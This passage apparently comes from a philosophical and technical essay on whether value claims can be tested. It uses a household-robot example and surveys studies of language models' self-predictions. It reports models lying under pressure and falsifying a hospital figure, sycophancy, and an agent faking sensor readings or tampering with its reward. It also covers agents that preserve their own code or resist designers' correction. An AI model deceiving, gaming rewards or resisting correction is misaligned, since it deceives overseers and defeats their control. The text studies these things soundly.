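Including the standard in a larger group of beliefs does not by itself make it testable. If we remove "distress is bad" from such a group, the remaining beliefs about the resident, the battery and the robot still predict the same observations. The statement would contribute a prediction only if the group also connected badness with something observable, for example by saying that people tend to recognize what is bad.

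### The burning cat and the vapour trail

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that even this connection would not help. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) describe his main example, in which someone sees hoodlums burning a cat and immediately thinks "that's wrong!" In a parallel case, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by.

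As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explain, Harman accepted that there are moral observations and that the physicist relies on background beliefs just as the passer-by does, so his argument is not simply that observation shows what happens and not what ought to happen. He argued that the two thoughts differ in what best explains them. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton. Explaining the passer-by's thought requires only the burning cat and the passer-by's belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, whether or not cruelty really is wrong.

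Suppose that 99 in 100 people with the passer-by's upbringing would have that thought on seeing the cat. If their upbringing and what they see stay the same, the figure is 99 in 100 whether or not cruelty is wrong, so the thought doesn't favour either hypothesis. By contrast, a vapour trail might have a probability of 0.9 if a proton passed and 0.05 if none did, so seeing one makes the odds of a proton 18 times higher.

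Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he thought they explain, among other things, why people act as they do. One of his examples was Hitler, whose moral depravity seems to partly explain what he did. Sturgeon also objected to the idea that the moral facts could change while everything else stayed the same. Burning a live cat for fun could not have been innocent, so for the hoodlums to have done nothing wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as burn an old cushion. A passer-by who saw that clearly would not have thought it was wrong. So in a sense the thought that the act was wrong depends on its wrongness, as the physicist's thought depends on the proton.

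Harman answered in 1986 that this kind of dependence is too weak. Even someone who believed that moral facts had no effects could accept it, because moral facts change when natural facts do, and the natural facts might be the only causes. Similarly, when a car hits a pedestrian on a sunny day, the car's shadow doesn't cause the injury, even though the car would not have hit the pedestrian if no shadow had crossed the road.

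One can argue in Sturgeon's defense that the same reasoning threatens ordinary science. The motion of molecules fully explains why a hot pan burns a hand, yet nobody concludes that the pan's temperature explains nothing. Temperature is a feature of that motion. If wrongness is likewise a feature of natural facts, it can explain whatever they explain.

This is a good defence of moral explanations, but it assumes that we already know which natural feature wrongness is. Suppose one person identifies wrongness with causing needless suffering and another with damaging somebody's property. They can agree on everything about the hoodlums, the cat and the thoughts of passers-by. They might also find that suffering predicts protest much better than property damage does. But this would not give someone who cares only about property a reason to care about suffering, unless they also wanted to avoid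 protest. Physicists have to make background assumptions too, but rival assumptions about temperature usually predict different thermometer readings somewhere.

### What a fully informed judge would approve

Another proposal defines the standard as a prediction about how a judge would react. Roderick Firth, a former student of Lewis, suggested in 1952 that an action is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

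Peter Railton (1986) used a similar idea to define what is good for a particular person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids, so those are good for him. Lonnie can learn this from experience, without consulting his better-informed self. If there is no milk and he drinks water instead, he may feel better and begin to want water when he is ill. This resembles Dewey's method, and what the fully informed Lonnie would want for him defines what the method is supposed to find.

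These definitions fit Lewis's conditional. S is a judge considering an action, A is giving the judge all the facts, and E is the judge's approval. But nobody can carry out A. An agent can only give a judge a few more facts and observe whether the judge approves. Suppose the household robot locks the front door at night and the resident approves. The robot mentions that the lock might delay an escape from a fire, and the resident disapproves. It then explains that the door opens from the inside without a key, and the resident approves again. Each step tests a prediction about how the resident will respond, but none shows whether the resident would approve after learning all the facts.

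If the resident's opinion stays the same through the next fifty facts, the robot has some reason to expect that it won't change again. But there is reason to distrust this extrapolation from tested cases to one that can't be tested. A little more information usually improves people's judgment, but complete and vivid information might have strange effects. Someone who could vividly imagine everything living on a kitchen table might never enjoy a meal again, but that wouldn't show that the meals were bad.

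According to the Stanford entry on Dewey's moral philosophy, his work contains a further objection to ideals of this kind. People with complete information would not want to learn anything more, but learning is part of what makes a human life good. Railton's version partly avoids this problem because it depends on what the informed Lonnie would want his ignorant counterpart to want, which might include going to the library. The entry also criticizes most present-day theories of this kind for improving people's information but not their character. For example, a sadist who knew everything about pain might want to cause more of it.

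Firth required more of his observer than knowledge, so the observer would not share the sadist's personal motives. But each added requirement needs a reason. Two judges who know all the facts could still disagree about a plan that would badly hurt one person and slightly benefit a thousand. A dispassionate judge might approve of it, while one full of sympathy might not. A psychologist could in principle predict both reactions, but could not find out by experiment which judge was ideal.

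Firth thought one could work out the observer's qualities from the procedures that people treat as rational when they settle moral questions. For example, they discount the opinion of someone who stands to gain and give more weight to someone who knows the case well. An investigator could observe such practices. But some communities have also discounted the opinions of women or foreigners, and an ideal built from their practices would include the same prejudice. To exclude that prejudice, the investigator would have to judge some of the practices mistaken.

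If the description of the judge uses only factual terms, such as "knows these facts" and "has no money at stake", the prediction's meaning is clear, but one can still ask why that judge's approval should matter. If it uses terms like "wise" or "fair-minded", the approval obviously matters, but nobody can identify the judge without already having a view of what wisdom or fairness requires. Ayer's argument against other definitions also applies here, because there is no contradiction in saying that a fully informed judge approved of something bad.

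That argument concerns what "good" already means, and Ayer did not object to people giving the word a new meaning. A robot's makers could decide that "good for the resident" will mean whatever the resident would approve of after discussing the facts with a doctor for an hour. The robot could then test many of its forecasts of that approval by arranging the discussion. If another manufacturer chose a discussion with a priest instead, the two robots could predict the same responses to both discussions and still treat the resident differently.

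## Commitments about the agent's own conduct

The household robot's makers told it never to enter the bedroom at night. The robot can observe its own movements, at least if its map and clock are right, whereas nobody can observe what a fully informed resident would approve of. The robot can therefore forecast how often it will break this commitment and check the forecast every morning.

### A forecast of violations

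The commitment can be written as a general value function that uses the robot's current policy and a cumulant that is 1 each time the robot enters the bedroom and 0 otherwise. The cumulant is summed without discounting from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., so the function's value is the expected number of entries per night.

That number can differ from the chance of a bad night. Suppose that on one night in a hundred the robot gets confused and goes in and out ten times. The expected number of entries is 0.1, but the chance of any entry is only 0.01. To forecast the chance, the robot has to end the sum at the first entry, as in its battery forecast. *Recovery RL* (2020), a method for training robots to avoid violations, uses a forecast of this kind:

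Q = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q′]

Here c is 1 if the current state violates the constraint, and Q′ is the forecast one step later. The factor (1 − c) ends the sum when a violation occurs. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) similarly interprets its forecast as a probability of failure, because its agent can fail only once per episode. Discounting future violations makes the forecast lower than this probability. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as only 0.35.

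Limiting the expected number of violations also limits the chance of any violation, because the chance can't be higher than the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to replace a limit on the chance with a limit on the expected number, which is an ordinary sum. But the two limits are not equivalent. The confused robot would meet a 5 per cent limit on the chance of a bad night but exceed a limit of 0.05 expected entries.

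### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot has gone n nights without entering the bedroom. If the probability of a violation is p each night, and the nights are independent, the chance of no violations in n nights is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent. For more than about thirty nights, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

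After 30 clean nights, the bound is about one violation in ten nights. After 3,000 clean nights, which take more than eight years, it is about one in 1,000. A robot at that bound would average between three and four violations over the next ten years. If every rate seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/3,002 as the single best guess for the chance of a violation on the next night. Both numbers stay above zero however long the clean record is, so the record can't prove that the robot will never commit a violation.

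A manufacturer could collect records of 3,000 nights in one evening from 3,000 identical robots. Those nights might not be independent, since a single software fault or power cut could affect every house. Some nights also provide no evidence. If the resident keeps the bedroom door shut all winter and the robot can't open doors, its winter record doesn't show what it would do if the door were open.

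The bound applies to the average over nights like those in the record, and the true rate on a rare kind of night may be far higher. If the resident fell and called for help from the bedroom on average one night in 3,000, a robot that went in every time would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record over 3,000 nights. If the resident then became frail and called every week, the robot would break its commitment every week. The guarantee in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) is limited in a similar way, because its proof assumes accurate failure forecasts only for states and actions that the agent has experienced.

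The record is also evidence only about the policy that produced it. If a software update leaves the robot's actions the same in every situation it has met, the record from earlier nights still applies. But if the updated robot takes a short cut past the bedroom that the old one never took, the record contains no evidence about the short cut.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested a change of this kind in assistants built on language models. They wrote a file describing an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and remembers three occasions when it resisted pressure to cut corners. They ran three models with and without the file on decisions from 12 regulated fields, for a total of 5,760 runs. Every model first stated that it would comply with policy. Under pressure, however, the compliance rates of some pairs of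 models with the same file differed by more than a single model's rate varied between sessions. The file greatly improved compliance in one model and made little difference in the other two, so an operator can't assume that a written commitment will have the same effect after an upgrade.

### The shopper and the detective

An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows the difference between a commitment and a forecast of the same conduct. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the basket doesn't match the list, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects the basket, as Thompson explains in an encyclopedia entry also called *Intention* (1998). Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

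Suppose the robot's log shows that it entered the bedroom at 2:10. Its forecast for the night was too low, so it should raise it. The robot also broke its commitment, but here, in Anscombe's phrase, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance", so it should change its conduct, for example by taking a wider turn at the end of the hall.

The general value function has the same formula in both cases, but the robot responds to a violation by changing its estimate in one case and its policy in the other. As with the battery penalty, accurate forecasts alone would not stop the violations.

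Some violations result from mistakes of judgment. If the robot's map shows the bedroom door a metre too far to the left, it needs to correct the map. A commitment may also need revising, perhaps because the floor slopes and the robot can't help rolling in, or because the resident wants help after a fall. But these reasons concern what is possible or desirable. The robot's entry into the bedroom counts against a forecast that it would stay out, but doesn't by itself count against the commitment.

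### Intention as a kind of belief

The distinction is easy to miss in English because a sentence like "I am going to stay out of the bedroom" can express a plan or a prediction. Some philosophers think the two are closely connected, because intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), by Kieran Setiya, cites Paul Grice's observation that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not."

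In David Velleman's early version of the view, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. He holds that people want to know what they are doing, so expecting to do something gives them a motive to do it. Setiya and Gilbert Harman instead describe an intention as a belief about one's action that can itself guide and motivate the action. On either account, the shopper's list is partly a prediction, and a robot that intends to stay out of the bedroom but enters it has a false belief as well as a broken commitment.

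Michael Bratman objected that Velleman's motive would apply to too many beliefs. Someone who expects to trip over a step would have a motive to trip. A robot with a general drive to confirm its expectations might likewise spill water because it expected to.

Other objections concern people who intend something without believing they will do it. In Donald Davidson's example, someone presses hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies and doesn't know whether the tenth is coming through. If it is, they are making ten copies intentionally. One reply is that they only intend to try, but then someone who tried and made nine copies would have done everything they intended. Setiya suggests a weaker claim, that forming an intention makes a person more confident than they would otherwise be. This fits Davidson's example better, but it makes the belief a less complete account of the intention.

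Another problem is that people usually decide to go for a walk because they want some air, without first gathering evidence that they will go. Grice objected that if deciding were a way of forming a belief, it would be "licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman replied that a person may form a belief without prior evidence if they know that forming it will make it true. Rae Langton compared this to faith, as when someone believes they can leap a chasm because the belief will carry them across. Setiya answers that the exemption from evidence may depend on knowing how to do the thing, as a practised walker does but most people leaping a chasm do not.

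The dispute affects how much of an intention an observer could test. If an intention includes a belief, the agent's later conduct can show that the belief was false. But when the belief and the conduct don't match, changing either one would make the belief true, so the aim of having true beliefs doesn't explain why the robot should change its conduct rather than its belief. Explaining that seems to require something like Anscombe's distinction, even if Velleman and Setiya are right that intentions involve beliefs.

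### Forecasts that change the conduct they describe

Unlike a weather forecast, a robot's forecast of its own conduct can affect the outcome, because the robot may use it to decide what to do. This can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the robot has a 10 per cent chance of entering the bedroom tonight unless it locks its wheels, and it locks them whenever its forecast is above 5 per cent. If its forecast is above 5 per cent, it locks its wheels and the true chance is zero. If its forecast is 5 per cent or lower, it leaves them unlocked and the true chance is 10 per cent.

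A more gradual response solves this problem. If the robot takes more care as its forecast rises, so that the true chance is 10 per cent minus the forecast, a forecast of 5 per cent is accurate. This forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it remains true after the robot reacts to it. Alternatively, the robot can make a separate forecast for each policy, giving 10 per cent with its wheels unlocked and zero with them locked. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the robot does next, and they are more useful for deciding what to do.

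There can also be too many fixed points. A robot that does whatever it expects to do would be perfectly accurate whether it believed "I will enter every night" or "I will never enter." Its resident would strongly prefer one of these two robots to the other, but both would get the same score for accuracy.

This affects whether an agent can treat its own future choice as an ordinary fact, as it sometimes should. In one of Bratman's examples, a person intends to mail some bills on the way to work but knows they are forgetful and doubts that they will, so they would be wise to leave the bills on top of their keys. A robot that expects an update next week should likewise predict what the updated robot will do, because its present decisions may not control what that robot does.

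An agent's past conduct doesn't settle a choice the agent is still making. Suppose a robot has entered the bedroom on nine of the last ten nights. It might reason that it will probably enter tonight, so it may as well turn off the alarm on the bedroom door. The record is relevant evidence for an observer, but the robot is treating as settled something it is still deciding, and turning off the alarm makes another entry more likely. It would do better to compare the consequences of going in and staying out, choose, and then use its record to estimate how reliably it carries out such choices.

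### Language models' predictions about themselves

Language models make it possible to study these questions on a large scale, because researchers can ask a model what it would do and then put it in the situation many times. An early study, *Looking Inward* (Binder and others, 2024), fine-tuned (further trained) a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Looking Inward* took this as evidence of privileged access, a way for a model to know about itself that an observer with the same records lacks. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for similarity, since models predict similar models better and every model is most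 similar to itself.

The most thorough recent test is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured 12 model versions on nine evaluations, including how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back and how often it lies under pressure. Each evaluation covered many conditions, such as different school subjects. The researchers asked for a predicted rate in each condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

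| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own answer, given its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Its own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
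| Other models' measured behaviour, with nobody asked | 0.53 |

The models seem to have known something about how AI systems behave, but little about themselves. They also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". Where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer, whatever the subject.

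On some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was almost nothing specific to each model to know, so a poor result there means little. But on the three evaluations where they differed most, the correlations in the first row of the table were still close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.08.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer, such as the second word, rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. Its predictions of how it behaves across many situations barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. When they instead trained models on the models' own measured rates of behaviour, the training changed the behaviour as well as the predictions, so a model could partly be describing its earlier behaviour. They call this a fixed-point problem.

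Some fine-tuned models correctly describe their new habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a model that learned from examples of insecure code and could then state that its code was insecure, without being trained to say so. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that this ability is easy to produce with very little added training, but is specific to each task.

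### Stated dispositions and preferences

Poor results from giving language models psychological questionnaires might only show that questionnaires written for people don't suit them. Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated examples of the models' actual responses. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so there were real differences in behaviour to detect. The models' answers about wordiness were a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

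*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into about 2,300 requests for advice. All 25 models tested rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. In scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

Statements about preferences predict behavior more reliably in some settings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of entities from a set of 72 and asked them to choose one from each pair. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers also told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn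 money for one of the entities. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a similar limit with seven models. A ranking based on each model's choices predicted its other choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other documents, promising that the best entry would bring about an outcome the model ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the document written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The models could write better documents and the judges could recognise them, since documents written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

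These results fit together if stated preferences predict answers to similar questions much better than they predict effort. Advice about donations is closer to a preference question than the quality of a translation is. The form of the question also matters. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticize the common practice of forcing a model to pick one of two options. Contreras found that direct questions and short scenarios about the same habits produced unrelated rankings of the models. Similarly, people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differ more from their conduct when the problems give less context, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026).

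### When a model does what it judged wrong

When a model lies after predicting that it would be honest, its prediction was false. If it had instead judged that lying is wrong, that judgment may still be correct, because the lie is a mistake of performance in Anscombe's sense, an error in what the model did.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured mistakes of this second kind. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited an average of 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on a figure below 30. When asked in the third person what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose to enter the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, more often than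 in matching scenarios without the pressure.

The gap depended on how developers had trained the models after the initial training on text. Of two models built on the same Llama-3.1 weights, Meta's showed a gap and another institute's showed none that the test could detect. In the two models that had the gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their judgments. But reasoning also moved OLMo-3 toward following a written rule when the rule harmed someone else. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 4,941 scenarios, a gap between models' stated values and the dialogue they wrote persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly.

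### Who runs the test

In nearly all these experiments, researchers staged the situations, kept the records and compared them with what the model had said. A model usually can't see what it did in other conversations, so it could not have made the comparison itself. Even when Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own behavior, an outside model made better use of them.

A model with the right tools can test itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model access to its own API. To check whether an applicant's name affected its decision, the model can send the same application without the name to a fresh copy of itself and compare the two decisions. An outsider with the same access could run this experiment equally well.

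The household robot could use this method to check what it would do if the resident fell at night. It could run its current policy in a simulated house where a voice calls for help from the bedroom at three in the morning, and count how often the simulated robot goes in. If it stayed out in all of 300 runs, the upper bound on its chance of going in would be about one in 100 for that situation, provided the simulation was realistic and the runs were independent. Given that result, the resident might well ask for a robot that would go in to help.

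## Valuing the sensor reading or the world

The household robot's third commitment is to keep the plants watered in a room without sensors. Suppose its makers put a moisture probe in the pot and give the robot a reward of 1 for each day the probe reads "wet". The robot can then check its reward forecast every day. But watering the plant gives a "wet" reading only 95 per cent of the time, because some of the water runs off, while leaving the probe in the watering can gives one 99 per cent of the time. The robot expects a reward of 0.95 a day for watering and 0.99 for moving the probe, so it moves the probe, and its forecasts remain accurate even though the plant dies.

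The same can happen with any score that depends only on what the agent observes. Two ways of behaving that lead to the same observations get the same score, whatever else they do to the world. The agent can check such a score from its own record, but it has no reason to produce the observations in the way its designers intended. It will fake them only if it can, and if faking is easier or more reliable than the real thing. The designers could also penalize putting the probe in the can, since the robot's history includes its actions, but they would then have to anticipate other ways of faking the reading, such as using wet cloths or ice cubes.

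### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modelled such tricks with an imaginary device that they called a delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a program to the box. The box applies the program to the environment's next observation before the agent receives it. At first, the program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents based on AIXI, which differ mainly in what they maximize:

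| Agent | What it maximizes | What it makes the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives with each observation | The highest possible reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by observations, as soon as possible | The shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Any sequence that is easy to predict |
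| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Nothing, at least most of the time |

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the first agent assigns probability p to the box's existence and expects an average reward of r per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least p per step. Not using it brings at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes a reward of 1 at every step if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever p is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

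The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations that rule out many hypotheses about its environment. It learns nothing about the environment outside the box from observations it programmed itself, so it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that seeks only knowledge doesn't particularly value healthy plants, and might let a few die to learn how long they survive.

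The third row of the table shows a problem with grading an agent only by its forecasts. The agent could get a perfect grade by covering its camera.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' own code. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it can collect the maximum reward forever if nothing interferes with it. It can fake the reward and leave its other observations accurate, so it can still detect danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because they have to fake the observations that would warn them of danger.

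These informal arguments assume ideal agents that have already discovered the box. They show what would maximize each score, but a real agent with limited experience may never find the box.

### Computing utility from a model

One response is to treat the reward as evidence about what to value. Hibbard describes a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent has a pool of possible utility functions and updates the probability of each on the evidence. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to "watered plants are worth 1" and 0.1 to "wet readings are worth 1". Moving the probe to the can then has an expected utility of about 0.1, while watering the plant scores well under both functions. The designers still have to specify what counts as evidence for each function, and that specification limits how right the agent can be about its values.

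Hibbard proposes computing utility from a learned model, as in the example of the quiet dogs, and tested this on two toy worlds with a delusion box. In the second, the agent observes a single bit that normally copies a hidden bit. The hidden bit gets a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the hidden bit, and it can overwrite its observation with any value.

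The agent can find out by experiment that the observation and the hidden bit differ. If it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. The agent then has a good reason to keep its observations accurate. With accurate observations, it can predict the hidden bit with certainty on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites the observation permanently, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

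Unlike Ring and Orseau's agents, Hibbard's agent calculates its utility from its actions as well as its observations. The household robot would have a record of putting the probe in the can, so under its model a "wet" reading would no longer be evidence about the plant.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. In a world without chance, an agent with a perfect model could also stop looking, because it would already know what it would see. The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. An agent that valued only its readings could make the same mistake, but an agent with a model-based utility is also wrong about how well it is doing. It may be confident that the plants are wet when they are dry,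 and a reading can show which is true only if the agent has good reason to trust the sensor.

### True and observed reward

A reward signal can also go wrong without anyone interfering with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives the example of a house robot that steps into the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper models both deliberate and accidental errors as a corrupt reward Markov decision process, in which a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. The error is the same on every visit to a state, so it doesn't average out as random noise would. This also differs from the case where rewards are accurate but the agent sometimes can't see them.

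No agent does well in every case if any true reward and any corruption are possible. Suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between showering and baking cakes. It observes a reward of 1 an hour in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world, the observed rewards are the true ones. In another, both are wrong, and only baking has any true reward. The robot's observations are the same in both worlds whatever it does, so it cannot test which one it is in.

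If the robot spends k hours in the shower, its true return is k in the first world and 10 − k in the second. A robot that knew which world it was in would get 10 in either. The shortfall, called regret, is 10 − k in the first world and k in the second. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. The general theorem has the same proof. Every world has a counterpart with the rewards reversed and the observations unchanged, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the highest possible regret.

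The designers might also know that the sensor works in certain places, such as the laboratory, and fails in only a few others. The paper proves that this knowledge alone doesn't guarantee that the agent does well, even in worlds that are otherwise easy, where it can reach every state, stay there, and find plenty of high rewards. An agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in a corrupt state. An agent that reasons about the true reward can do just as badly, because it has to pick the reading that most probably indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that reading.

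Both agents learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state. If the shower falsely produces the highest reading, nothing the robot observes elsewhere contradicts that reading.

### Two reports against one sensor

The paper therefore lets the agent observe the reward of one state while in another, and calls this decoupled feedback. For example, the robot might hear a story about someone who spent all day in the shower, or ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

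Suppose the sensor in the shower shows a reward of 1. The resident in the kitchen tells the robot that standing in the shower is worth 0, and a visitor in the hall independently says the same. The robot knows that at most one of the three places corrupts what it observes there.

| True reward for showering | Sources that must be wrong | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The resident and the visitor | No |
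| 0 | The sensor | Yes |

The true reward must be 0. If the robot had asked only the resident, it would have one source for each answer and no way to choose between them. In general, if at most q places are corrupt, the robot needs reports from more than 2q places, so that the correct reports always outnumber the wrong ones. One report from a place that is certainly safe would also be enough. The paper proves that an agent with access to such reports for every state can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time.

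A robot is unlikely to know the exact number of faulty sources. Suppose instead that each source is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, and that the robot starts out considering rewards of 0 and 1 equally likely. If the true reward is 0, the probability of these reports is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. If the true reward is 1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the odds are nine to one in favour of 0. But if the visitor only repeated what the resident had said, their two reports count as one and the odds are even again.

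The reports can also become corrupt. The paper describes an agent that finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. The method assumes that only a limited number of sources will fail together, and an agent that can influence many of its sources may exceed that limit. Separately, people who judge the robot may have seen only part of what it did.

Without outside reports, an agent can reduce the damage from a faulty sensor by choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards. If a hundred places have high readings and one of those readings is wrong, a robot that chooses at random will end up in that place only 1 per cent of the time. A robot that always goes to the highest reading might end up there every time. Choosing at random still doesn't tell the robot which reading is wrong.

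### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. A computer program usually produces the reward by turning information about the world into a number. An agent may change the program, which the paper calls reward function tampering, or change the information the program receives, as the robot did with its moisture probe.

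They exclude cases where the program works as written but rewards the wrong thing. In one boat-racing game, an agent scored highly by circling and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Its designers had chosen a score that didn't require winning, and the agent had not interfered with anything.

One of their examples shows why the two kinds of tampering need different solutions. An agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. With one diamond and three rocks on the grid, the most it can earn without tampering is 1. If it can reverse the signs in the program that computes its reward, it can push in the three rocks and receive 3. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will do this. But an agent that evaluates plans with its present reward function will predict three rocks in the goal area, score the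 plan at −3 and leave the program alone.

Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement under their existing utility function. Such an agent never has a reason to replace that function, even if the function is mistaken. If the designers accidentally reversed its signs, the agent will count their correction as a loss and may try to prevent it.

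Using the present function doesn't stop an agent from faking its inputs, because a fixed program will count a picture of a diamond as a diamond. Everitt and colleagues analyze this second problem using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward. If the robot's reward depends on the probe's reading, such a chain runs through the reading. If its utility depends on the state of the plant, the reading can affect that utility only through what the robot does next. The robot's only reason to interfere with the probe is then to make it more informative, for example by wiping off the mud.

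### When the model changes

The list of possible readings from a probe stays the same however much the robot learns, but its model of the world can change. A utility function defined on the model's states can therefore lose its meaning when the agent adopts a better model. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that this goal has no obvious equivalent if the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms in the old sense. De Blanc calls the set of states and objects in an agent's model its ontology, and the loss of meaning an ontological crisis.

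AIXI avoids the crisis because its reward is part of its observations. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about the world and the reward is only a proxy for it. De Blanc instead proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the old utility function. A good translation should work in both directions and let either model simulate the other. For example, an agent could translate a state from the new model into the old, predict an action's result there, translate back, and get nearly the prediction the new model would have made. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. De Blanc adds up the mismatches in all these predictions and looks for the translation with the smallest total.

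The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best of ten computer searches found this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
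| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

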